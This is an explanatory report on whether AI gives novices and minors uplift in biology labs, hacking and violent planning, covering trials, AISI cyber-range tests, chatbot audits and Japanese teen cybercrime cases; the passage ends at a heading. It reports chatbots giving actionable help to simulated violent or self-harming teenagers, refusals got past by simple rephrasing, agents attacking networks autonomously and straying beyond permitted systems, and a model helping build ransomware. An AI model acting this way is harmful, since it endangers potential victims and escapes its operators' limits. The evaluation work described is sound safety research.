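But tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on manual skill, yet more than half of the internet group learned to do it. DNA assembly was much harder, even though an important part of it is choosing the right pieces from a list, which needs no dexterity. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that AI would help most with this task, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%. In the trial itself, 18% succeeded without AI and 16% with it. The models' suggestions often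 included the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models supports this. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reports that the models often gave incorrect advice. It also indicates that 2026 models give better advice on choosing DNA pieces and an assembly method. If bad advice caused many of the failures, newer models could raise success rates even if novices' practical skills stayed the same.

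Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than on an experiment. The number of people who learned to grow cells without a teacher supports their argument, but about 94% of participants still failed to complete the core tasks, even though someone else had equipped the laboratory. Lack of skill stops most beginners for a couple of months, but the trial cannot show whether it would stop someone who kept trying for two years.

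### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics say the trial studied the wrong people. Trained biologists can make better use of a new model, so they should benefit from it before beginners do. By the time a trial finds that novices have become dangerous, trained people may have been dangerous for a while. Two past cases partly support this argument. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

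The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a massive scale, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. The trained group would pose the greater threat only if its members were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

About 6% of the novices in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks, so even trained people who never failed would be only about 17 times as likely to succeed. But a real weapon requires many more steps, and a novice's chance of completing all of them could easily be thousands of times lower than an expert's. The comparison also assumes that the wish to kill is equally common in both groups, which nobody has shown.

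The critics' point about timing holds even if novices are the larger threat, because a trial with trained people could give an earlier warning. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experienced biologists. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies but expects them to be much harder to run, since experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. It may be better to start with people who have a biology degree and a little laboratory experience, because they are more numerous than experts and more capable than beginners.

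### Models since the trial

AI developers have released several generations of models since the summer of 2025, but there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes repeating such trials about every six months, and Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it plans to repeat and refine its own.

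Most of the evidence on newer models so far comes from tests without human participants. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A novice often could not supply such a hint. However, the projects came from drug discovery and genomics, where choosing the next experiment is probably harder than following an established procedure.

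Automation could eventually matter more than better advice. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the machines that carry them out. The person making the request needs less practical skill, although people still had to build the laboratory, prepare its materials and deal with some equipment failures. The demonstrations used DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, and did not test whether a novice could use the system to do anything dangerous.

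## Trials and retests of hacking by beginners

Hackers do all their work on a computer, so an AI system that can run programs may be able to both explain an attack and carry it out. Researchers first tested AI as an adviser to beginners, much as they had in biology. In 2026, RAND repeated one of those tests with an AI agent in place of the human participants and got a very different result.

Most of these tests use capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants break into a practice system and prove it by finding text hidden inside. *Hacking with AI*, from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, describes a June 2023 experiment with only four people, three of whom had never coded. ChatGPT seemed to help the beginners produce working code faster, but they struggled to spot its mistakes.

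### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned a much larger trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people with some background in cybersecurity (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Participants had eight hours for three exercises, each covering an attack from start to finish.

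Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Most of the trial's estimates for completing an exercise were not statistically significant, and the 18-point gap may be due to chance. If half of the participants were novices, each group had about 40 of them, and with success rates of, for example, 30% and 48%, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. It is even less certain that novices gained more than technical participants.

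Among participants who completed an exercise, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these results were not significant either. Because they cover only people who finished, the true time saving would be larger if AI helped some slower participants to finish.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a query. Of those participants, 40% needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed people down, so the trial may understate what novices could do with a less restricted model.

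### Help in getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance at every stage.

Modest help with every step of an attack can raise a novice's chance of completing it more than greater help with one step. Suppose an attack has four steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each, which gives about a 6% chance of completing all four. Raising the chance to 90% on the first step alone brings the total to 11%, while raising it to 70% on every step brings the total to 24%.

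Help with getting started would mostly bring in people who would otherwise have given up at the start, and many of them would get stuck later. Help with carrying out attacks would also make existing attackers more dangerous. RAND advises AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and advises companies to keep fixing known flaws and to expect attackers to persist for longer.

### How beginners use the help

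Beginners using a model may achieve much less than the model could alone. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 contestants in a 24-hour university hacking contest, all of whom could consult an AI assistant. Only one was still at school, so the study provides almost no evidence about minors.

Among contestants who reported little expertise in either security or AI, 85% solved at most one of the 17 challenges, while 91% of those who knew little about security but were experienced with AI solved more than one. The weakest teams often gave the assistant the whole challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, but this worked less often than novices' attempts in general. Novice AI users ran into 91% of the refusals and similar safeguard errors.

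During the contest, Tang and colleagues gave the same challenges to AI agents working alone. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It took about four hours and cost about $95. The contestants had access to the same underlying model, but the agent had the advantage of running its own tools and didn't depend on a beginner to ask the right questions.

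In another contest, AI seems to have helped experienced teams most. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports results from 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams made sizeable gains, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in other ways. The organiser, Hack The Box, also sells security training. RAND's trial had given hints that novices gain more from AI than technical people do, but this contest is a reason to doubt that this is always true.

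### The retest

In June 2026, a month after its first study, RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same exercises to Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available in April. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, and together they cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only to deal with frozen programs.

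The retest was not a randomised trial, and no beginners took part. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install the agent could have done the same, which is plausible because the researchers contributed so little. However, the retest differed from the trial in both using newer models and letting an agent do the work, so it cannot separate the effects of these two changes. One model also built on progress that another had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning about systems that their owners only partly repair after a break-in.

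Capture-the-flag exercises are also standard in security training, so a model has little reason to refuse them. The retest does not show whether the same agent would have attacked a real company on request.

### Why the retest changes the question

The first trial measured what people could do with advice from a chatbot. Beginners had to understand the advice, notice its mistakes and carry it out, and they could fail at any of these steps. An agent does most of this itself. Once an agent can finish an attack alone, a trial of chatbot advice no longer measures the main risk, so the first trial's mostly insignificant results give little reassurance about what the same novices could do with an agent.

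A user with an AI agent still needs a target, a wish to attack it and a model that will carry out the request, but technical skill matters much less. The 15-year-old who attacked Yahoo in 2000 relied on programs that other people had written, and an agent can write and run such programs on demand. Researchers need to know how often agents succeed alone, how much guidance they need and how reliably safeguards stop them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose including an AI-only condition in uplift trials, which would help answer the first question.

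The retest also applies to minors more readily than the laboratory trials do. Fifteen-year-olds may not be able to follow hours of technical advice, but most could give an agent a short instruction, and many could afford $20. Any evidence that minors have used agents to attack real systems would come from police and court records.

Signs of the change had appeared earlier. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Bakker and Hastings (2025) connected GPT-4o, by then an old model, to a hacking game for beginners. Working alone, the model often produced the correct command on its first attempt, faster than a person could, but it failed some tasks.

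Models have improved quickly since then. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Length here means the time a human expert would need. At that rate, it would roughly triple in the eight months between August 2025, the date RAND gives for the trial's best models, and April 2026.

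### Where skill still helps

On harder targets, a skilled person may still add a lot. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 people on penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They matched participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one of each pair to work with an AI agent. After eight hours, 65% of the people with the agent had broken into the internal part of a practice network, compared with 15% of those without it.

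In the only run that Yu and colleagues report of the same agent working alone, it found more flaws than the average person without AI but did not get into the internal network. A stronger model might have succeeded. The people who used the agent intervened 1,131 times in total, and in almost half of these cases they told it what to do next, which a beginner might not know.

Beginners may also find it harder to control an agent. Of the 20 participants with the agent, 15 went outside the systems they had permission to test, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, a white paper on AI use in hacking competitions, describes behaviour consistent with contestants deploying systems they could not fully supervise or predict. A teenager practising legally could therefore attack a system without meaning to.

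### Agents against stronger networks

The AI Security Institute has tested agents on more realistic targets called cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In April 2026, it found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, could complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's retest, averaged 16 steps. Solving RAND's exercises was clearly easier than taking over even a weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

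By December, newer models had beaten a much harder range. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

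| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. On this evidence, AI systems can now reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without humans, at least when nobody is defending the network. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 had said that they "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans.

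AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given "only a high level desired goal", which a beginner can supply as easily as an expert.

But a member of the public would not have had the same help from these models. AISI tested them with cyber safeguards disabled and says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

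GPT-6 Astra also has limits when tested on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

Safeguards and access limits are much less effective for open-weight models. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between the best open-weight models and the leading models had narrowed from 6 to 10 months in 2025. It cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in capability.

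### What the exercises leave out

Capture-the-flag exercises contain flaws planted for participants to find, whereas a real system may have no flaw that an attacker can use. AISI's latest range partly avoids this problem because nobody planted a route into it, but neither that range nor RAND's exercises had defenders who could respond. In a real company, a clumsy agent might set off an alarm and lose its access within minutes, and a beginner might not realise why. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests would cost more and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

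The tests also leave out how AI helps defenders. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes a UK government exercise in which teams used advanced models to look for weaknesses in public government code and produced 407 security findings. Some of the flaws could have let attackers bypass logins or run their own code. Finding flaws before attackers do should reduce the number of easy targets, but only if someone fixes the flaws. Beginners are most likely to succeed against systems that nobody maintains, and RAND considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to break into many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

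## Tests with accounts posing as teenagers or attackers

The trials described so far measured what adult volunteers could do with AI, and some of the researchers deliberately used models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. In an audit, researchers instead ask an ordinary AI service for help it should refuse.

### How an audit works

Researchers invent a user, usually with an age, a country and a reason for asking. They register an account with those details, ask the chatbot a list of questions and label each answer. Their choices at each step can change the result.

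Registering an account with an age of 13 may turn on stricter settings, if the service has any. Some researchers skip the account and send their questions through an API, which gives software developers direct access to a model. This makes it practical to repeat a question many times. But an API request includes no registered age, and the model may not receive the instructions the company adds in its own app.

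Results also depend on how researchers question the model. A single question gives the model little evidence of what the user wants, while a long conversation can contain obvious warning signs. Researchers who rephrase a refused question and try again will usually record more failures than those who accept the first refusal.

Graders then have to decide which answers count as assistance. One group may count any answer that could lead to injury, while another may count only answers that go beyond what a quick web search would find. Many answers contain both a warning and the information requested, and auditors generally count these as failures. The graders often work for the organisation that designed the test. If they know which company's chatbot wrote an answer, or hope for a striking result, they may mark borderline answers more harshly. A second grader reduces this risk, especially one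 who doesn't know which chatbot wrote each answer.

Some audits report counts instead of rates. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a US campaign group, had adults talk to Character.AI's role-playing bots through accounts registered to children, and logged 173 instances of emotional manipulation and addiction. A count like this grows with the length of the conversations, so comparing services requires knowing how many messages the researchers exchanged with each one.

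### "Killer Apps"

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, published *Killer Apps*, a study done with CNN. In November and December 2025, researchers tested ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. They analysed 720 responses, an average of 72 per chatbot.

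Hart's *Chatbots encouraged 'teens' to plan shootings in study* describes 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland. They included school attacks, assassinations and bombings. The simulated user first showed clear signs of mental distress, then asked about past acts of violence, and finally asked about targets and weapons. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that the researchers planted clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of misogynist forums. The conversations therefore contained plenty of evidence that something was wrong before the user asked the most dangerous questions.

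On average, the chatbots gave what CCDH calls "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted more than half the time, and the other two, My AI and Claude, mostly refused.

Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. Those responses make up almost two thirds of all the discouragement in the study, so the other nine chatbots must have averaged about 5%. My AI refused most requests too, but it did not reliably try to talk the user out of violence. CCDH found seven cases in which Character.AI encouraged the user to commit violence, which none of the other chatbots did.

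CCDH's category of assistance is broad. Kaun (2026), CCDH's head of public affairs, lists advice on where to buy weapons and which ones cause the most harm, but also maps of schools and political offices. Many schools publish maps for visitors. A rate that counts a campus map and detailed advice on weapons equally is a much better measure of how often the chatbots failed to react to the user than of how dangerous their answers were.

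### Which ages the accounts declared

Most descriptions of the study present all the users as children. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), the minutes of a briefing by Kaun, says the researchers set up the accounts as 13-year-old users. Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* says they posed as 13-year-old boys.

This is unlikely to be true of every account. When the researchers ran the tests, Anthropic's terms required Claude users to be at least 18, so the Claude account probably declared an adult age. If it did, Claude, which refused most reliably, was responding to the content of the conversation and not to an age setting. The comparison with the other chatbots would also be partly between adult and teenage accounts. That probably doesn't give Claude an advantage, since a company has more reason to restrict what it tells a 13-year-old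 than what it tells an adult.

The study also didn't test matching adult accounts on the same services. It shows that most of the chatbots helped users who claimed to be 13, but not whether they would have helped an adult more.

### The companies' replies

Most of the companies that responded said they had improved their products since the tests. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. Character.AI said that its site has prominent disclaimers and that conversations with its characters are fictional.

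The release of new models makes the results out of date, but it doesn't show that they were wrong when the researchers collected them. The new models may not be safer, either. CCDH's researchers questioned whether Claude would still do as well, because Anthropic had since weakened a long-standing safety pledge. Character.AI's reply is less convincing, because a disclaimer that a character is fictional doesn't make real information about a real target less useful.

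OpenAI also called the study misleading. It would be misleading to treat 75% as the share of violent plans that chatbots assist in real life, because CCDH wrote the scenarios and nobody knows how many real users ask similar questions or give such obvious signs of their intentions. But this criticism doesn't explain why two chatbots refused most of the requests when the others did not.

### "Fake Friend"

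An earlier CCDH report, *Fake Friend* (August 2025), describes two tests of ChatGPT with questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Both used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. In the first, researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States and asked ChatGPT 20 prepared questions from each. They also followed up on the model's suggestions, and when it refused a question they made simple changes to the request. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 questions (75%). CCDH counted an answer as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour.

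In the second test, the researchers sent each of the 60 questions through the API 20 times. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful. A second researcher checked the labels, and the two settled disagreements in discussion with a third. This is more careful than having one person grade everything, although all three worked on the same campaign.

The 53% figure, which news outlets repeated most, comes from the API, where no account had declared an age. Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, reported the study under a headline about harmful advice "half the time", as if the figure described what happened when the researchers posed as teenagers.

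The 1,200 API attempts are also a smaller sample than they appear, because they consist of 60 questions asked 20 times each, and the model was quite consistent about which questions it would answer. It gave harmful responses in 638 of the 720 attempts at 36 of the questions (89%) and in none of the 480 attempts at the other 24. Repeating the questions therefore added little information about how the model would treat new ones.

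The overall rate depends mainly on which questions CCDH chose. Some were requests no responsible adult would help a child with, while others could come up in an ordinary health lesson. The 60 questions were not a random sample of what troubled teenagers ask, and even if they had been, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points either way.

The teenage accounts received more harmful answers than the API. CCDH suggests this is because ChatGPT's app gives the model additional instructions that make it more compliant. That is possible, but the researchers' persistence after refusals may be enough to explain the gap. The tests showed no sign that declaring an age of 13 provided much protection in the summer of 2025.

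For *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then provided the detailed help anyway. OpenAI did not dispute the findings in the statement quoted by FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. It said that some conversations start out harmless and "can shift into more sensitive territory", and that its work was continuing.

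### Later tests of ChatGPT

CCDH repeated its questions after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Kaun reports that 53% of GPT-5's responses were harmful, up from 43% for the earlier model, and that 99% encouraged the user to continue, up from 9%.

However, the retest's figures for the earlier model do not match those in *Fake Friend*, which found that 53% of responses were harmful. *Fake Friend* also found follow-up suggestions in 297 harmful responses alone, which is 25% of all 1,200. The retest's 43% and 9% probably come from a different set of responses or a different version of the model. Comparing the retest's figure for GPT-5 with the original report's figure for GPT-4o therefore does not show that nothing changed, and GPT-5 may still have done worse in a fair comparison.

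In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. The company said it had stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to a CTV report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). Less than two months later, the children's media charity Common Sense Media reported that some of the protections did not work as intended and that the product posed an "unacceptable risk" to children (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The product failed in five areas, according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026).

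Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers in 2025, so its judgement became harsher after OpenAI introduced a product specifically for them. This does not necessarily mean that the answers got worse, since a rating can also fall because a company promises more than it delivers. The charity's senior AI director told the US Senate that it tests chatbots with accounts modelled on teenagers and works with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine (Torney, 2025).

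CCDH tested ChatGPT again in November 2026 to check the protections that OpenAI had promised for children. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), CCDH found that 41% of responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when the researchers used simple methods to get around refusals. OpenAI had also promised to notify parents when a child appeared to be in crisis, but CCDH says it failed to do so in almost all cases.

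The drop from 53% to 41% doesn't establish an improvement, because the first figure came from an API with no declared age and the second from simulated children. The 41% also doesn't show how much the teenage protections help. If adults asking the same questions received harmful answers 80% of the time, the protections would cut the rate by about half, but if adults also received them 41% of the time, the protections would have no effect. To measure the effect, researchers would need to ask the same questions on the same days from accounts that differ only in age.

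The effect of simple workarounds is probably more important than either figure. The harmful share doubled within a single test, so differences between the tests can't explain the increase. A teenager who keeps trying after a refusal would have a very different experience of the same product from one who gives up.

### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tested a much wider range of models, 27 in all. It asked them almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses. Each was a single question in English with no conversation before it. The group announced the results that July in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The benchmark covered attackers of any age, so it provides no separate evidence about minors.

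Graders judged that around a third of responses gave a would-be attacker usable help "beyond what is easily found by web search". The models refused completely in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About three quarters of the responses that weren't full refusals must therefore have given usable help. Two open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed complied with almost every request, but they were too few to account for much of the overall rate.

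Claude and Falcon3 ranked safest, closely followed by a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom with the altered models. Whether a model was open or closed did not determine its ranking. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about several other kinds of weapon, which suggests that developers have trained them mainly on the most recognisable threats.

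The models also relied heavily on what users said about themselves. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the researchers changed only the stated purpose of a request. In *Killer Apps*, the simulated users made their intentions unusually obvious, so a chatbot that did well by noticing such signs may still help an attacker who hides the plan.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because it asked only single questions and covered 26 of the 151 uses it had identified. Longer conversations could well produce more help, but models might refuse many of the other 125 uses more often, so the overall rate could be higher or lower. The claim that a third of the responses were useful also depends on the graders' judgements, and the announcement omits who the graders were and how they decided what a web search would easily find.

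### Would a search engine have given the same help?

The three main audits set different standards, and the rates are lower where the standard is stricter.

| Audit | Who seemed to be asking | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Killer Apps* | A distressed user with signs of violent intent | Actionable assistance | About 75% |
| *Fake Friend*, API test | A user of no stated age in most cases | An answer that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour | 53% |
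| Tech Against Terrorism | An unknown user asking a single question | Help beyond an easy web search | About 33% |

The audits also used different questions and models, so the standard explains only part of the gap. But only Tech Against Terrorism tried to exclude information people could easily have found anyway. The two CCDH rates have no such baseline, so they cannot be read as uplift. The problem is clearest for Perplexity, an AI search engine. Its 100% rate in *Killer Apps* may partly reflect the normal function of a search engine, which is to find public information and pass it on.

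CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, argues that chatbots make a difference by speeding people up. He told reporters that a user can go from a vague violent impulse to a more detailed plan "within minutes" (The Star, *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks*, 2026). This is plausible, since a chatbot can combine scattered information and fit it to one person's situation. An audit could test this by giving a second group of researchers the same goals but only a search engine, then comparing how long each group took and how good its results were. The planning trials in biology used this kind of comparison, and some found much less benefit than the chatbots' answers alone would have suggested.

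The objection that the same information is available through a search engine is weaker when the user has already revealed an intention to hurt someone. A shop assistant may sell kitchen knives to anyone, but should stop when a customer mentions wanting to stab a classmate, even if another shop sells the same knives. A chatbot in that situation should likewise be judged on whether it responds to the warning. *Killer Apps* measured this fairly directly, and most of the chatbots did not respond adequately.

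Harmful answers have clearly persisted through several changes of model, so the companies can't dismiss every audit as out of date. CCDH found them in large numbers in August 2025, again with GPT-5, and again in November 2026, after OpenAI had introduced protections for teenagers. The rates aren't comparable, however, and because models change within months, a rate from 2025 is weak evidence about the model someone is using today.

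The most useful result is the difference between services. In *Killer Apps*, one chatbot assisted every time and another refused most of the time in the same scenarios, so refusing was technically possible. Claude also ranked among the safest models in the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark, which used different questions and graders, so its result in *Killer Apps* is less likely to be due only to CCDH's choice of scenarios.

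A chatbot can score well on these tests and still refuse too many harmless questions. One that refused every question about violence, drugs or mental health would get a perfect score, but it would be useless to a pupil writing about a political assassination and could turn away a teenager looking for help. Auditors could measure this by including harmless questions on the same subjects and reporting how often each service refuses them.

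## Cybercrime cases involving teenagers and amateurs

Audits show what a chatbot will tell a researcher posing as an attacker, while criminal cases involve people who intended to break the law. The main question in each case is whether AI gave the person an ability they lacked or saved them time on something they could already do. Police statements rarely contain enough detail to answer it.

### Three cases in Japan

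Some of the best-documented cases of minors using a chatbot for computer crime come from Japan. In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 for fraudulently taking out Rakuten Mobile phone lines. According to The Japan Times (2025), police believe the boys obtained at least 2,500 lines in about six months and sold them for cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million (about $50,000). They logged in to other people's accounts with passwords bought online, and the 16-year-old led the work on a program that ordered the lines automatically. All three admitted the allegations.

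Accounts of ChatGPT's role differ. NTT Security Japan's *サイバーセキュリティレポート 2025.03* (2025) says the 16-year-old made the program with ChatGPT. Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), which the company later updated with this case, says the boys used AI to work more efficiently and speed up processing, which would mean AI mostly saved them time. Either way, the scheme also depended on stolen passwords and on buyers for the lines, and the boys found both through other people. In March 2025, police rearrested two of the boys on suspicion of using stolen card details to buy about ¥3.5 million of goods.

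The second case involves far more victims. In December 2025, police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over a January 2025 attack on the company that runs the Kaikatsu Club internet cafes. Digital Watch's *Japanese high-schooler suspected of hacking net-cafe chain using AI* reports that the suspect's program sent about 7.24 million unauthorised commands to the company's servers and may have exposed the personal data of 7.3 million customers. The attack also disabled part of the company's app. Investigators say a chatbot helped build the program, but the suspect reportedly had programming experience and had won awards in competitions. AI therefore probably saved time here too, although it may have helped with parts he could not have written alone.

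In the clearest of the three cases, police arrested a 15-year-old on 6 July 2026 on suspicion of cancelling 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, the previous November. Antoniuk reports in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* that the service shut down for more than a month while the company repaired its systems and refunded customers. Police say the boy found a flaw by studying the service's network traffic and used ChatGPT to develop the program that exploited it.

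In an Asahi Shimbun report carried by Hiru News, the boy said he had taught himself to code at primary school and had written the cancellation program himself. He said it ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT for help and finished it in a different programming language. He may have exaggerated his skill, but his account fits the police description of how he found the flaw. If it is accurate, ChatGPT helped him speed up an attack that already worked, which may have increased the number of accounts he could cancel before the company reacted.

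No court outcome appears to be public in any of the three cases. Japanese family courts deal with most suspects under 20 in closed hearings, so the evidence about the chatbots may never become public. Police have disclosed nothing to suggest that any of these boys used an AI agent to carry out an attack autonomously.

### How AI's role grows in the retelling

Later accounts often leave out the suspect's existing skills. Rankiteo's *Rakuten Mobile*, a security company's blog post, says the Kaikatsu suspect had "no technical background" and presents the case as a sign of a new era of low-skill attacks. The claim about the suspect's background contradicts the reports of their programming experience and awards.

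The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected*, a machine-written entry in an incident database, correctly says that ChatGPT helped create the program but omits the boy's statement that he had already written a version himself. Anyone counting such entries would record the case as AI-assisted without learning that the suspect was a capable programmer.

The National Police Agency described the Kaikatsu attack differently in two reports. *令和７年における少年非行及び子供の性被害の状況について* (2026), a summary of juvenile crime published in February 2026, attributed what is evidently this attack to a program the boy had made himself, and did not mention AI. A month later, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026), a report on cyber threats, presented it as a leading example of the misuse of generative AI. The two descriptions are compatible, but they give very different impressions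 of how much the chatbot mattered. The second report also suggests that AI will make information useful for attacks more accessible to people without expertise. That may well be true, but this case is a poor example because the boy could already program.

### Adults who could not write the software

Some cases involving adults offer stronger evidence that AI gave offenders abilities they lacked. In October 2024, a Tokyo court convicted a man from Kawasaki of using AI services to create ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Trend Micro reports that the man had no work history in IT and told police he wanted to make easy money. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years.

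The conviction is stronger evidence than an arrest report because prosecutors had to present their case in court. But he was convicted of creating the program, and Trend Micro does not describe any attack with it. The case therefore shows that an amateur obtained malicious code from the chatbots of 2023, but not that he could have broken into a company and used it. He might also have obtained ransomware without AI, because criminal groups already rent it to people who cannot write their own.

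Anthropic described a more commercial case in its threat report of August 2025. A seller, apparently based in Britain, offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller depended on Claude to write the software and fix its core parts. If so, AI enabled an amateur to make ransomware that buyers could use without any AI, so the harm could extend well beyond one person. The conclusion is based on account records that only Anthropic can see, and it did not establish how much damage the buyers did.

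### The logs from Addis Ababa

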